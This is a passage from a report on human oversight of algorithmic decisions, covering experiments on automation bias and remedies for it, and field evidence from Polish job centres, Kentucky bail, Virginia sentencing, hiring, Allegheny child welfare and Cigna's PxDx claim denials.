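The laws described above assume that people can become better at noticing wrong outputs. For example, the AI Act relies on overseers being aware of automation bias, and Colorado requires reviewers to be trained. Researchers have tested several such remedies, mostly in short experiments. Some reduce the number of wrong outputs that people accept, but they can also make people reject correct ones.

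### Less reliance and better reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) defines overreliance as failing to correct a wrong AI prediction, and underreliance as failing to accept a correct one. A reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything will over-rely less but under-rely more, so her decisions may not improve.

How often a reviewer follows a system therefore does not determine how accurate her decisions are. Suppose the system is right in 20 of 30 yes-or-no decisions and the reviewer follows it 20 times. If she follows the 20 correct outputs and overrides the ten wrong ones, all 30 of her decisions are right. If she follows the ten wrong outputs and ten of the correct ones, and overrides the rest, ten of her decisions are right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses the same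 proportions to show that one rate of reliance can produce an accuracy of 100 or 33.3 per cent.

Some aids do no harm only because they have no effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were factually correct, with different kinds of help from a language model. Those who saw the model's judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people when the model was wrong. A debate format and plain search results didn't cause this problem, but they also didn't help when the model was right. The participants may have ignored them.

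### Warnings and training

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers that the system makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this with images of tissue samples and an invented disease. Participants diagnosed each patient by checking whether the sample had more dark or light cells. An AI made suggestions for the first 60 images, and its errors always went in the same direction. Participants then classified another 25 images without the AI.

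In the first experiment, one group learned that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, another that it was correct 80 per cent of the time, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. Although the two figures mean the same thing, the one about errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions and from repeating the AI's bias once they worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning also reduced how much people repeated the bias when working alone. In the third, people who had received a warning still made more errors with the AI than people who had never had its help.

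Most people could do this task well without help, so they lost little by distrusting the AI. A clerk who predicts loan defaults less accurately than the bank's software could lose much more by distrusting it. The effect of the wording is also uncertain. Vicente and Matute cite work by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer recommendations after learning how accurate the AI was, whether they heard about its successes or its errors.

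Training usually takes place long before the decision, which is a disadvantage. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. Experience does not fully protect people either, as in the knee study. In a mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent even among very experienced radiologists when the suggested rating was wrong.

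### Explanations of the output

Explanations are meant to let the reviewer see where the system's reasoning went wrong, which works only if the reviewer examines each one. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people more often form a general opinion of the system's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation can raise that opinion. Vicente and Matute report that the 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on people and AI found no significant difference in joint performance with or without explanations.

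How much people over-rely on AI depends at least partly on how hard its answers are to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

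A useful explanation for the loan applicant with a month between jobs would be "no salary recorded in March". A clerk with her payslips could check that in a minute, which is much less work than assessing her finances from scratch. Without the payslips, the explanation would only make the refusal sound better justified. A more detailed explanation can help if it makes checking easier. According to *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI showed part of its solution than when it gave no explanation, and least when it showed the complete solution.

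### Confidence and known error rates

Reviewers who have time to check only some cases would benefit from knowing which outputs are doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such a signal. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

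One group of doctors saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The researchers calculated the rating from the judgements of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

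This result is encouraging, partly because the comparison group was also trained in AI, so the signals added something that training had not. But the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the lights together, so either could have produced the gain. The overall score also combines cases where the advice was correct with cases where it was wrong. The extra work is mainly in running and checking three more models, since the doctors only had to look at a light.

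Other experiments are less favourable. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, assisted participants did worse than unaided ones on the model's mistakes, whether or not they saw its confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that users relied on the AI significantly more after seeing its confidence levels, and interpreted this as more accurate reliance. Showing users the AI's past performance brought no significant improvement. Users can rely less on a language model's answer when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, according to research cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026). This helps only if the model sounds uncertain mainly when it is wrong.

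The bank's software could assign high confidence to its assessment of the refused loan applicant because a missing salary usually predicts default. A green light would then discourage the clerk from opening the file that needed attention.

### A judgement before the output

Reviewers who must decide before they see the system's output can't simply adopt it, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Buçinca and colleagues tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance to make people think.

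The researchers recruited 260 people online in the United States. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. The AI was simulated and correct about 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the most important ingredient, which a careful participant could still see in the picture. The researchers analysed the results of 199 participants. Most of the others had repeatedly chosen ingredients that were not in the pictures.

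Some participants had no AI. Others received its suggestion immediately with an explanation, and in one version also a statement of confidence when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs added an obstacle:

- participants made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the suggestion;
- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion;
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it.

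Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 questions with a different design in each. The first question of each block was for practice, and three others had wrong advice. The table shows how often participants identified the ingredient that needed replacing.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |

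With forcing, the share of participants who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice more than tripled. Participants also followed the wrong suggestion in 48 per cent of cases, down from 64 per cent. Even so, people with no AI did much better on the same questions.

Across all questions, the forcing designs raised accuracy by only one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, a rough calculation from the averages implies that when the advice was correct, participants who saw explanations at once were right about 72 per cent of the time, and those with forcing designs about 67 per cent. This loss offset most of the forcing designs' gain on wrong advice. That may be a good result for a bank that cares mainly about catching wrongful refusals, but it is only partly an improvement in how people relied on the advice.

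The experiment also provides less evidence about prior judgement than its reputation suggests. The main results combine the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so a 30-second wait might have worked as well as an initial decision. The researchers did not test an AI without explanations either.

People also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the advice was wrong, they tended to perform better with systems they trusted and liked less. An employer who asked clerks which screen they preferred might therefore choose the one that made them least critical. Forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others when the task was to get the whole replacement right, but both groups improved by a similar amount when they only had to find the ingredient.

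Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric violence risk, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy mental effort. This result matters more for mandates than the meal experiment does, because predicting violence resembles the decisions that laws cover, whereas participants in the meal experiment could check a photograph to see whether the AI had missed an ingredient.

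Working alone before using a language model seems to help only when people have enough time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when people writing an essay could use a model. With enough time, those who got access late produced about as many arguments as people without AI and were less biased towards their own side. Those with access from the start or throughout produced the fewest arguments. When time was short, late access may have come too late to help. The experiment measured essay quality, not error detection, but it suggests that a clerk with one minute per file would gain little from having to decide first.

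### Direct answers and help with the steps

Spatola reports from his own research that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers instead of supporting their deliberation. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, the people who had grown reliant on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. He describes the link between direct answers and reliance as an association and gives no figure for its size. If the same pattern holds in ordinary work, testing reviewers in their first week will overestimate how many errors they catch a year later.

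Showing people two possible answers instead of one still helps them mainly when the model is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the model was not very confident. Seeing the model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People who instead answered smaller parts of a question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this difference.

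A bank could apply the second method by having the clerk use the payslips to answer "Did the applicant have a job throughout the year?" before the software calculates anything. This would take longer than confirming a score, but the clerk would supply information instead of approving a conclusion.

### Written reasons for agreement and disagreement

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with a system's output as well as when they override it. Reviewers then can't avoid writing a reason by confirming the output, and trying to write one might make them notice that there isn't one.

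The experimental support is mostly indirect. *Is That Clear?* cites research finding that questions that prompt users to reason about a language model's answer can help them recognise flawed claims. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) appears to credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that people rely less on AI if they must consider why its suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three designs Buçinca's team reported asked people to do that.

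A reviewer's written reasons would be good evidence of review only if they cited facts from outside the system's output. If that takes two minutes per file, 1,000 files need another 33 hours of work, and clerks under pressure will soon start pasting in a stock sentence.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer should notice what the first one missed, but the effect depends on what happens when the two disagree. In the earlier example, a bank has 1,000 refusals, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors but overturns 2 per cent of the correct refusals. The table adds an equally good reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first one's.

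| Rule | Wrong refusals that remain | Correct refusals overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Either of two reviewers can overturn | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| Both must agree to overturn | 32 | About 0 | 32 |

If all errors count equally, the bank should require both reviewers to agree before overturning a refusal. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongly granted loan, the bank should let either reviewer overturn it, even though this produces the most errors. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification likewise lets either checker reject a match.

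Both rules at least double the number of reviews, and as with biometric checks, they help less if the reviewers make the same mistakes. The second reviewer should decide without knowing the first one's answer, and preferably without seeing the score.

### Planted errors

Airport security tests its staff with planted errors. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then displays a message telling the screener that the weapon was artificial. Because real threats are extremely rare, the planted images give screeners something to find and let their employer measure how often they find it.

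*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar exercises for people who work with AI, using healthcare as its example. Organisations would plant mistakes in AI advice and check whether staff notice them. The paper does not test these drills in a trial. It defines over-reliance as trusting advice when one would have decided better alone, so a missed error proves over-reliance only if the person could have avoided it without the AI.

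Some indirect evidence suggests that seeing errors changes behaviour. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people followed an AI less after watching it fail early on, but note that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to rely on it. Suppose the bank's software errs in 1 per cent of cases and the bank plants errors in another 4 per cent. Its clerks will see errors in 5 per cent of cases, five times the software's real rate. This may keep them alert, but they may also overturn more correct refusals.

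Measuring one person reliably takes many planted errors. If a clerk catches 14 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be between about 46 and 88 per cent. Estimating it to within roughly ten percentage points either way would take about 80 planted files. If one file in every 50 is planted, she would have to process 4,000 files, and at ten minutes each the planted ones alone would take more than 13 hours. A bank can get a useful average for its whole staff much sooner.

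### Effects, costs and legal requirements

| Remedy | Effect on error detection | Cost | Required by a law described here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and training | Warnings help somewhat, but people still err more than without AI. Training alone seems weaker than help at the moment of decision | Little time, possibly more rejection of good advice | Yes, partly: the AI Act covers awareness and training, and Colorado requires trained reviewers |
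| Explanations | Helpful mainly when checking is easier than doing the task | Reading time, and possible unjustified trust | Partly: AI Act overseers must be able to interpret outputs |
| Confidence and error rates | Better diagnostic scores in one trial, mixed results elsewhere | Little reviewer time, but the signal must be reliable | Partly: AI Act overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, but no described law requires confidence for each case |
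| Prior judgement | Better as part of a group of forcing designs, but not in every task | More time, lower acceptance and some lost good advice | No, though it can help Colorado employers avoid the presumption |
| Reasons for agreement and disagreement | Only indirect evidence | Writing time, and a risk of standard phrases | No general duty, though *Loomis* requires sentencing judges to explain which other factors support the sentence |
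| Second reviewer | Depends on independence and on who can overturn | At least twice as many reviews | Only for remote biometric identification under the AI Act, with exceptions |
| Planted errors | Measures detection directly, with only indirect evidence that it improves detection | Time for planted files, and possible excessive suspicion | No |

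## Field data on how often officials and managers override algorithms

Administrative records show that officials override algorithms at very different rates. Counsellors in Polish job centres changed about 0.6 per cent of the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people, while judges in Kentucky rejected a bail recommendation in roughly half of the cases to which it applied.

### Polish job centres

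From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. Profile II gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Profile I, for people likely to find work by themselves, offered less. About a third of the unemployed ended up in profile III, which excluded them from most programmes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that nobody could appeal against a profile.

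The software applied a fixed formula to the answers to 24 questions. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that eight answers, such as age and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The software assigned each answer up to eight points, calculated one score for "distance from the labour market" and another for readiness to enter it, and recommended a profile. The counsellor chose the final profile but had to justify the choice only if it differed from the recommendation.

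The figure of 0.6 per cent comes from a 2015 labour ministry document. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014 and, at that rate, would have changed one or two of their profiles.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a looser figure, "below 4 per cent", citing Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022). This is compatible with the ministry's figure, but a rate just under 4 per cent would mean almost seven times as many changes. The ministry's figure comes from the first phase, when job centres had to profile everyone already on their books as well as new arrivals. Counsellors may have changed more profiles once they had cleared this backlog.

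Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska partly attribute the reluctance to the written justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change. Counsellors had little time to spare, as interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took no more than four minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

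Trust in the software does not seem to have been the reason. In the government's evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch cites, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Automation bias therefore explains the behaviour only partly, at best. A counsellor could think a profile was wrong and still decide that changing it wasn't worth the trouble.

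### Human decisions that the Polish figure leaves out

Polish counsellors also influenced profiles before the software calculated them. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and homelessness was not among the 22 answers the counsellor had to choose from. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's main problem was the lack of a registered address, and the answer about lacking job-seeking skills if she thought it was hygiene.

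Another question asked what the person would do to improve their chances of finding work. Someone might agree to commute three hours a day, but only for a good salary. The form had no room for that condition, so the counsellor had to decide whether the answer counted as willingness. The override rate does not include these choices, even though they could determine the profile.

This hidden discretion did not necessarily help the unemployed. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the score. The ministry advised staff to conceal the list of possible answers, so people could not see which ones the counsellor had ticked on their behalf. Some of those interviewed did not know they had a profile. Counsellors did decide, but at a stage where they did not have to give reasons and the person affected could not object.

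Practice also varied by area, which the national average does not show. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others its result was only part of a broader assessment. Some counsellors adjusted profiles to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

None of this evidence shows whether counsellors' changes made the profiles more accurate. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. This suggests that counsellors left serious faults uncorrected, but without an error rate we cannot calculate how many they missed.

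In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal held that parliament should have specified in the statute which personal data the system could use, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The government withdrew profiling in 2019 because of this ruling, which was not based on the counsellors' nominal review.

### Kentucky's recommendation on bail

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a defendant who could not pay $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

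From March 2011 to July 2013 the state used a checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and earlier misdemeanour convictions added two. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An official told the judge the risk level by telephone, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

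In June 2011 a new law added to this prediction a recommendation that judges not require money from defendants with a low or moderate score. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from this period. Ninety per cent of the cases had low or moderate scores. Before the law, judges released about 31 per cent of these defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by 15 percentage points, with no similar increase for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. On these figures, the recommendation increased release without money bail by about half, but judges still rejected it in about 54 per cent of these cases.

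Much of this disagreement was about policy. The legislature wanted far more people released without money bail than judges were used to releasing. Albright calculates that matching the judges' earlier practice would have meant recommending release without money bail only for scores below 4, not below 14. With that threshold, the same judges using the same predictions could have overridden far fewer recommendations. An override rate therefore depends on where the system's owner sets the threshold, as well as on how much people trust the predictions.

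The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore. Some of the increase could therefore have come from judges hearing a prediction they had not used before, although Albright estimates that they had already consulted the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. She separated this effect from that of the recommendation by comparing defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points, before and after the law. For defendants near this line, the recommendation alone raised the share of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 16 per cent.

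One of her comparisons covers people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points. Judges could tell without software that these defendants were low-risk, and already released 66 per cent of them without money bail. The recommendation gave judges little new information, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the judges' exposure to blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature. This fits the theoretical model in which people face an extra penalty for errors they make when they go against advice. But the data would look much the same if judges simply thought they should respect the legislature's wishes.

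Either explanation weakens a common defence of flawed systems, which is that the algorithm's recommendation is only one of many things people consider. Albright mentions a company that said this about doctors after its healthcare algorithm turned out to be racially biased. Judges in Kentucky also had other information and often rejected the algorithm's advice, but the advice still changed many decisions. A biased recommendation could do considerable harm even if people overrode it half the time.

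### Small effects on release, and judges' old habits

The change in bail decisions led to a much smaller change in how many defendants left jail before trial. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have risen to 100 per cent if judges had always followed the recommendation.

The increase of four points is consistent with Albright's 15 because the two figures measure different things. Some defendants would have paid their bail, so dropping the payment saves them money but doesn't affect whether they are released. If judges stop requiring money from 15 more defendants in every 100, and 11 of those 15 would have paid, only four more people are released.

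Megan Stevenson, who first studied the Kentucky law, examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that the effect also faded as judges gradually returned to their previous habits. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial increased along with the additional releases.

Judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. This did not necessarily widen the overall racial gap in detention, since Stevenson found no effect on that gap after accounting for regional trends.

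Kentucky stopped using this version of the checklist in July 2013, but it has assessed defendants' risk with some kind of algorithm since 1976.

Changes to recommendations can also make officials harsher. Albright cites work by Hausman (2024) on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose officers decide whether to detain people during immigration proceedings. When the agency removed recommendations to release people from its system, the release rate fell by 50 per cent. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the removal alone may not explain the fall. Still, the fall suggests that the officers' decisions depended partly on the system.

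### Virginia judges with a different aim

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a score predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The scores led judges to give high-risk offenders longer sentences and low-risk offenders shorter ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

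Judges in Virginia favoured young offenders when they departed from the algorithm's recommendations. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises the risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable. Many of these departures would be mistakes if sentencing aimed only to prevent crime, but they can be reasonable for a judge who also has to decide how much punishment a person deserves.

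It is therefore hard to tell from such departures how well the judges predict crime. Suppose a judge gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score, and the young man later commits a burglary. The court record would look the same whether the judge underestimated the risk or estimated it correctly but thought a long sentence would be unjust.

A mandate could require judges who override an algorithm to state whether they disagree about the facts or about the purpose of punishment, so that reviewers could tell the two apart. This would go beyond the explanation that *Loomis* requires.

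### Overrides that made decisions worse

Bail decisions offer a better test of prediction when the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, studied such a setting and found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it at their own discretion. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

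The other 10 per cent of judges outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. They seemed more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to dramatic events. Albright also cites the same work's finding that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

If a judge detains someone against an algorithm's advice, researchers cannot observe what that person would have done if released. Similarly, a bank never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Counting only the misconduct of released defendants would make a judge who detained almost everyone look excellent.

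Researchers can get around this when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The stricter judge releases 700, and 70 of them miss court or are rearrested. The more lenient judge releases 800, and 95 of them miss court or are rearrested. If the lenient judge released everyone the stricter judge would have released, the additional 100 defendants account for the 25 additional failures. Researchers can then ask whether the algorithm would have chosen a safer group of 100.

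This is a simplified version of the method, and the assumption about the two judges may be wrong. For example, one may be stricter about drugs and the other about violence. The comparison is also better evidence about a judge's overrides as a group than about any single override. A defendant whom a judge detained against the algorithm's advice can't use it to prove that the decision in her own case was wrong.

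Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li reached a similar conclusion about managers in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), which studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available, and the researchers counted these hires as exceptions to the test's advice.

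Introducing the test made new employees stay in their jobs about 15 per cent longer. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired employees who left sooner. If the exceptions had mostly reflected good private information, such as an impressive interview, these managers' hires should have stayed longer, or at least as long.

Under Colorado's rules, the managers who made the most exceptions would have the best evidence of independent review, even though their choices were the worst by this measure. A law that tests for independence therefore cannot guarantee good judgement.

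### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made more useful overrides. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on the county's records about the family. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, and no one noticed.

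*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, used the fault to compare the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have displayed. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

This is probably the best field evidence that reviewers can recognise a system's errors. The screeners did not know about the fault, so they were not obeying a warning. They had the caller's account and could look at information about the family, which may have made a wrong score seem implausible.

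Judges have followed faulty calculations more readily. Albright describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and these mistakes influenced the sentences judges imposed. One possible reason for the difference is that a child's case file may contain facts that contradict a risk score, such as several earlier reports about the same child, while a criminal file has no document showing that the recommended sentence should have been 30 months instead of 36.

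Even so, the Allegheny result concerns the tool's errors, not children's safety. A screener who ignores a faulty score of 3 because the family seems to be in trouble has probably corrected the tool, but the child may turn out to have been safe. The studies of bail and hiring have gaps of their own:

| Setting | Evidence that an override was mistaken | What this evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
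| Bail | More misconduct than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release | The harm that detention does to defendants and their families |
| Hiring | Shorter employment for the hires of managers who make more exceptions | How well people worked, and how rejected applicants would have done |
| Child welfare | A recalculated score that differs from the displayed one | Whether the correct score was right about the child |

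The omission in the hiring study could matter to an employer, because a manager might knowingly hire a student who will leave after eight months but serve customers better than anyone else. If many exceptions were like this, the study would understate how well the managers chose.

### Why some officials follow and others refuse

Kentucky judges refused advice much more often than Polish counsellors, but lack of time alone cannot explain the difference, since both usually had only a few minutes. People in a hurry tend to do what is easiest, and refusing was easier in Kentucky, where a judge could continue with a familiar practice by saying two words on the telephone, than in Poland, where a counsellor who disagreed had to type a justification and leave a record for the ministry.

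The risk of blame also encouraged overrides in Kentucky and discouraged them in Poland. McKay points out that releasing someone can turn out badly in public, but detaining someone cannot visibly fail in the same way. Kentucky judges who rejected a lenient recommendation therefore usually took the safer course for themselves. In Poland, it was safer for counsellors to accept the profile. A person wrongly placed in profile III received little help and could not appeal, whereas a counsellor who changed the profile might have to defend the change to a supervisor.

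On this account, officials in both countries tended to protect themselves. In Kentucky this often led them to override the system, and in Poland it led them to agree with it. Neither the high override rate nor the low one is good evidence that officials examined each person's case carefully.

An algorithm's recommendation can change which decision is safer for an official. Albright cites reports that judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. After such a case, an official may well hesitate to be more lenient than the software recommends.

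Professional position probably also matters, because judges are used to deciding independently, while Polish counsellors were supervised and had heavy caseloads. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish algorithm in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, argues that earlier research focused too much on the limits of human thinking. It identifies four kinds of influence on oversight by frontline staff: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The duty to justify changes, the shortage of staff and the green warning on the screen all fit this argument, and training counsellors about automation bias would not remove any of them.

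A purely defensive explanation doesn't fit the Allegheny screeners, who resisted faulty scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides. The approval requirement may have helped, because a supervisor who agrees shares the responsibility. A counsellor in Poland, by contrast, had to justify a change alone and feared the supervisor's reaction.

Requiring Polish officials to give reasons for agreeing with the algorithm, as well as for disagreeing, would have removed part of the imbalance. But interviews lasted about five minutes, and giving reasons each time would have left even less time for the questions.

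## Investigations of nominal review in welfare and health insurance

Polish counsellors had about five minutes for each unemployed person. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected on medical grounds. The report drew on internal company records and interviews with former staff. Internal records, court filings and public inquiries can show what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what happened to anyone who disagreed, which override rates do not.

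### How Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches

In many American states, an insurer may reject a claim for medical reasons only after a company doctor has reviewed it. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect this doctor, known as a medical director, to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy before deciding.

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") uses a list of tests and treatments the company accepts for particular conditions. Software compares the procedure on each claim with the diagnosis and flags any mismatch. A medical director then signs the denials in batches, and each patient receives a doctor-signed letter saying that the treatment was not "medically necessary". Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or 0.2 seconds per claim.

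Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way. At 1.2 seconds each, the claims took all the doctors together about 100 hours. One doctor working eight hours a day for 40 days works 320 hours. At five minutes each, the claims would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 78 full-time doctors over the same two months.

Some reviews may have been much longer than the average, but the doctors had time for very few of these. Even if they spent no time on the other claims, 100 hours would have allowed five-minute reviews of only 1,200 claims, or 0.4 per cent of the total. One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

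A doctor who doubted a denial would have had to stop and look for the patient's file. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished anyone for doing so, but the company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Like the bank clerk without the payslips, the doctors had no other information in front of them to check a denial against, so warnings about automation bias would not have helped.

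Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings" and that PxDx automatically approves claims with correct diagnosis codes. Cigna also said that describing PxDx as letting doctors reject claims without examining them was "incorrect", but declined to explain further. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not prevent anyone from receiving care.

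This reply is partly compatible with the evidence. The same software could approve many claims quickly. Because nobody outside Cigna knows how many it approved, outsiders cannot calculate from the 300,000 denials what share of claims the company rejected. But fast approvals do not explain how a doctor can judge medical necessity in about a second, and a patient whose claim is denied after treatment still has to pay for it.

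### Why a full review would not have paid

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing a cheap claim could cost more than paying it. Normally a nurse screened a claim before a medical director looked at it, and former executives said processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore simply paid many small bills. PxDx made denying them worthwhile because the doctors no longer had to open a file.

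In an internal presentation from 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can detect nerve damage from diabetes, to the PxDx list. The company was paying every claim for the test without review. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a full review had cost $200, reviewing those denials would have cost almost $3.6 million, so the change would have saved money only if Cigna did not fully review the claims.

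The legal duty to have a doctor review denials could have discouraged Cigna from rejecting small claims, because a real review was so expensive. Such deterrence is one of the theoretical arguments for mandates. Cigna removed the deterrent by treating an electronic signature as a review.

Muney defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to reject, including some for care that might harm the patient. He may be right that the list was usually correct and that reading the file would seldom have changed the result. That is a reason to let insurers deny some claims automatically and tell patients they have done so, but it does not justify sending a letter that implies a doctor considered the case.

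A former executive who helped design PxDx said that colleagues thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone", but that Cigna's legal department approved it. Responding to a reporter's description of the system, the Maryland Insurance Administration said that if medical directors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would find it hard to meet the state's requirement to be objective and flexible in each case. California law is now clearer on this point, because SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the patient's clinical history.

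### What appeals corrected, and what they left

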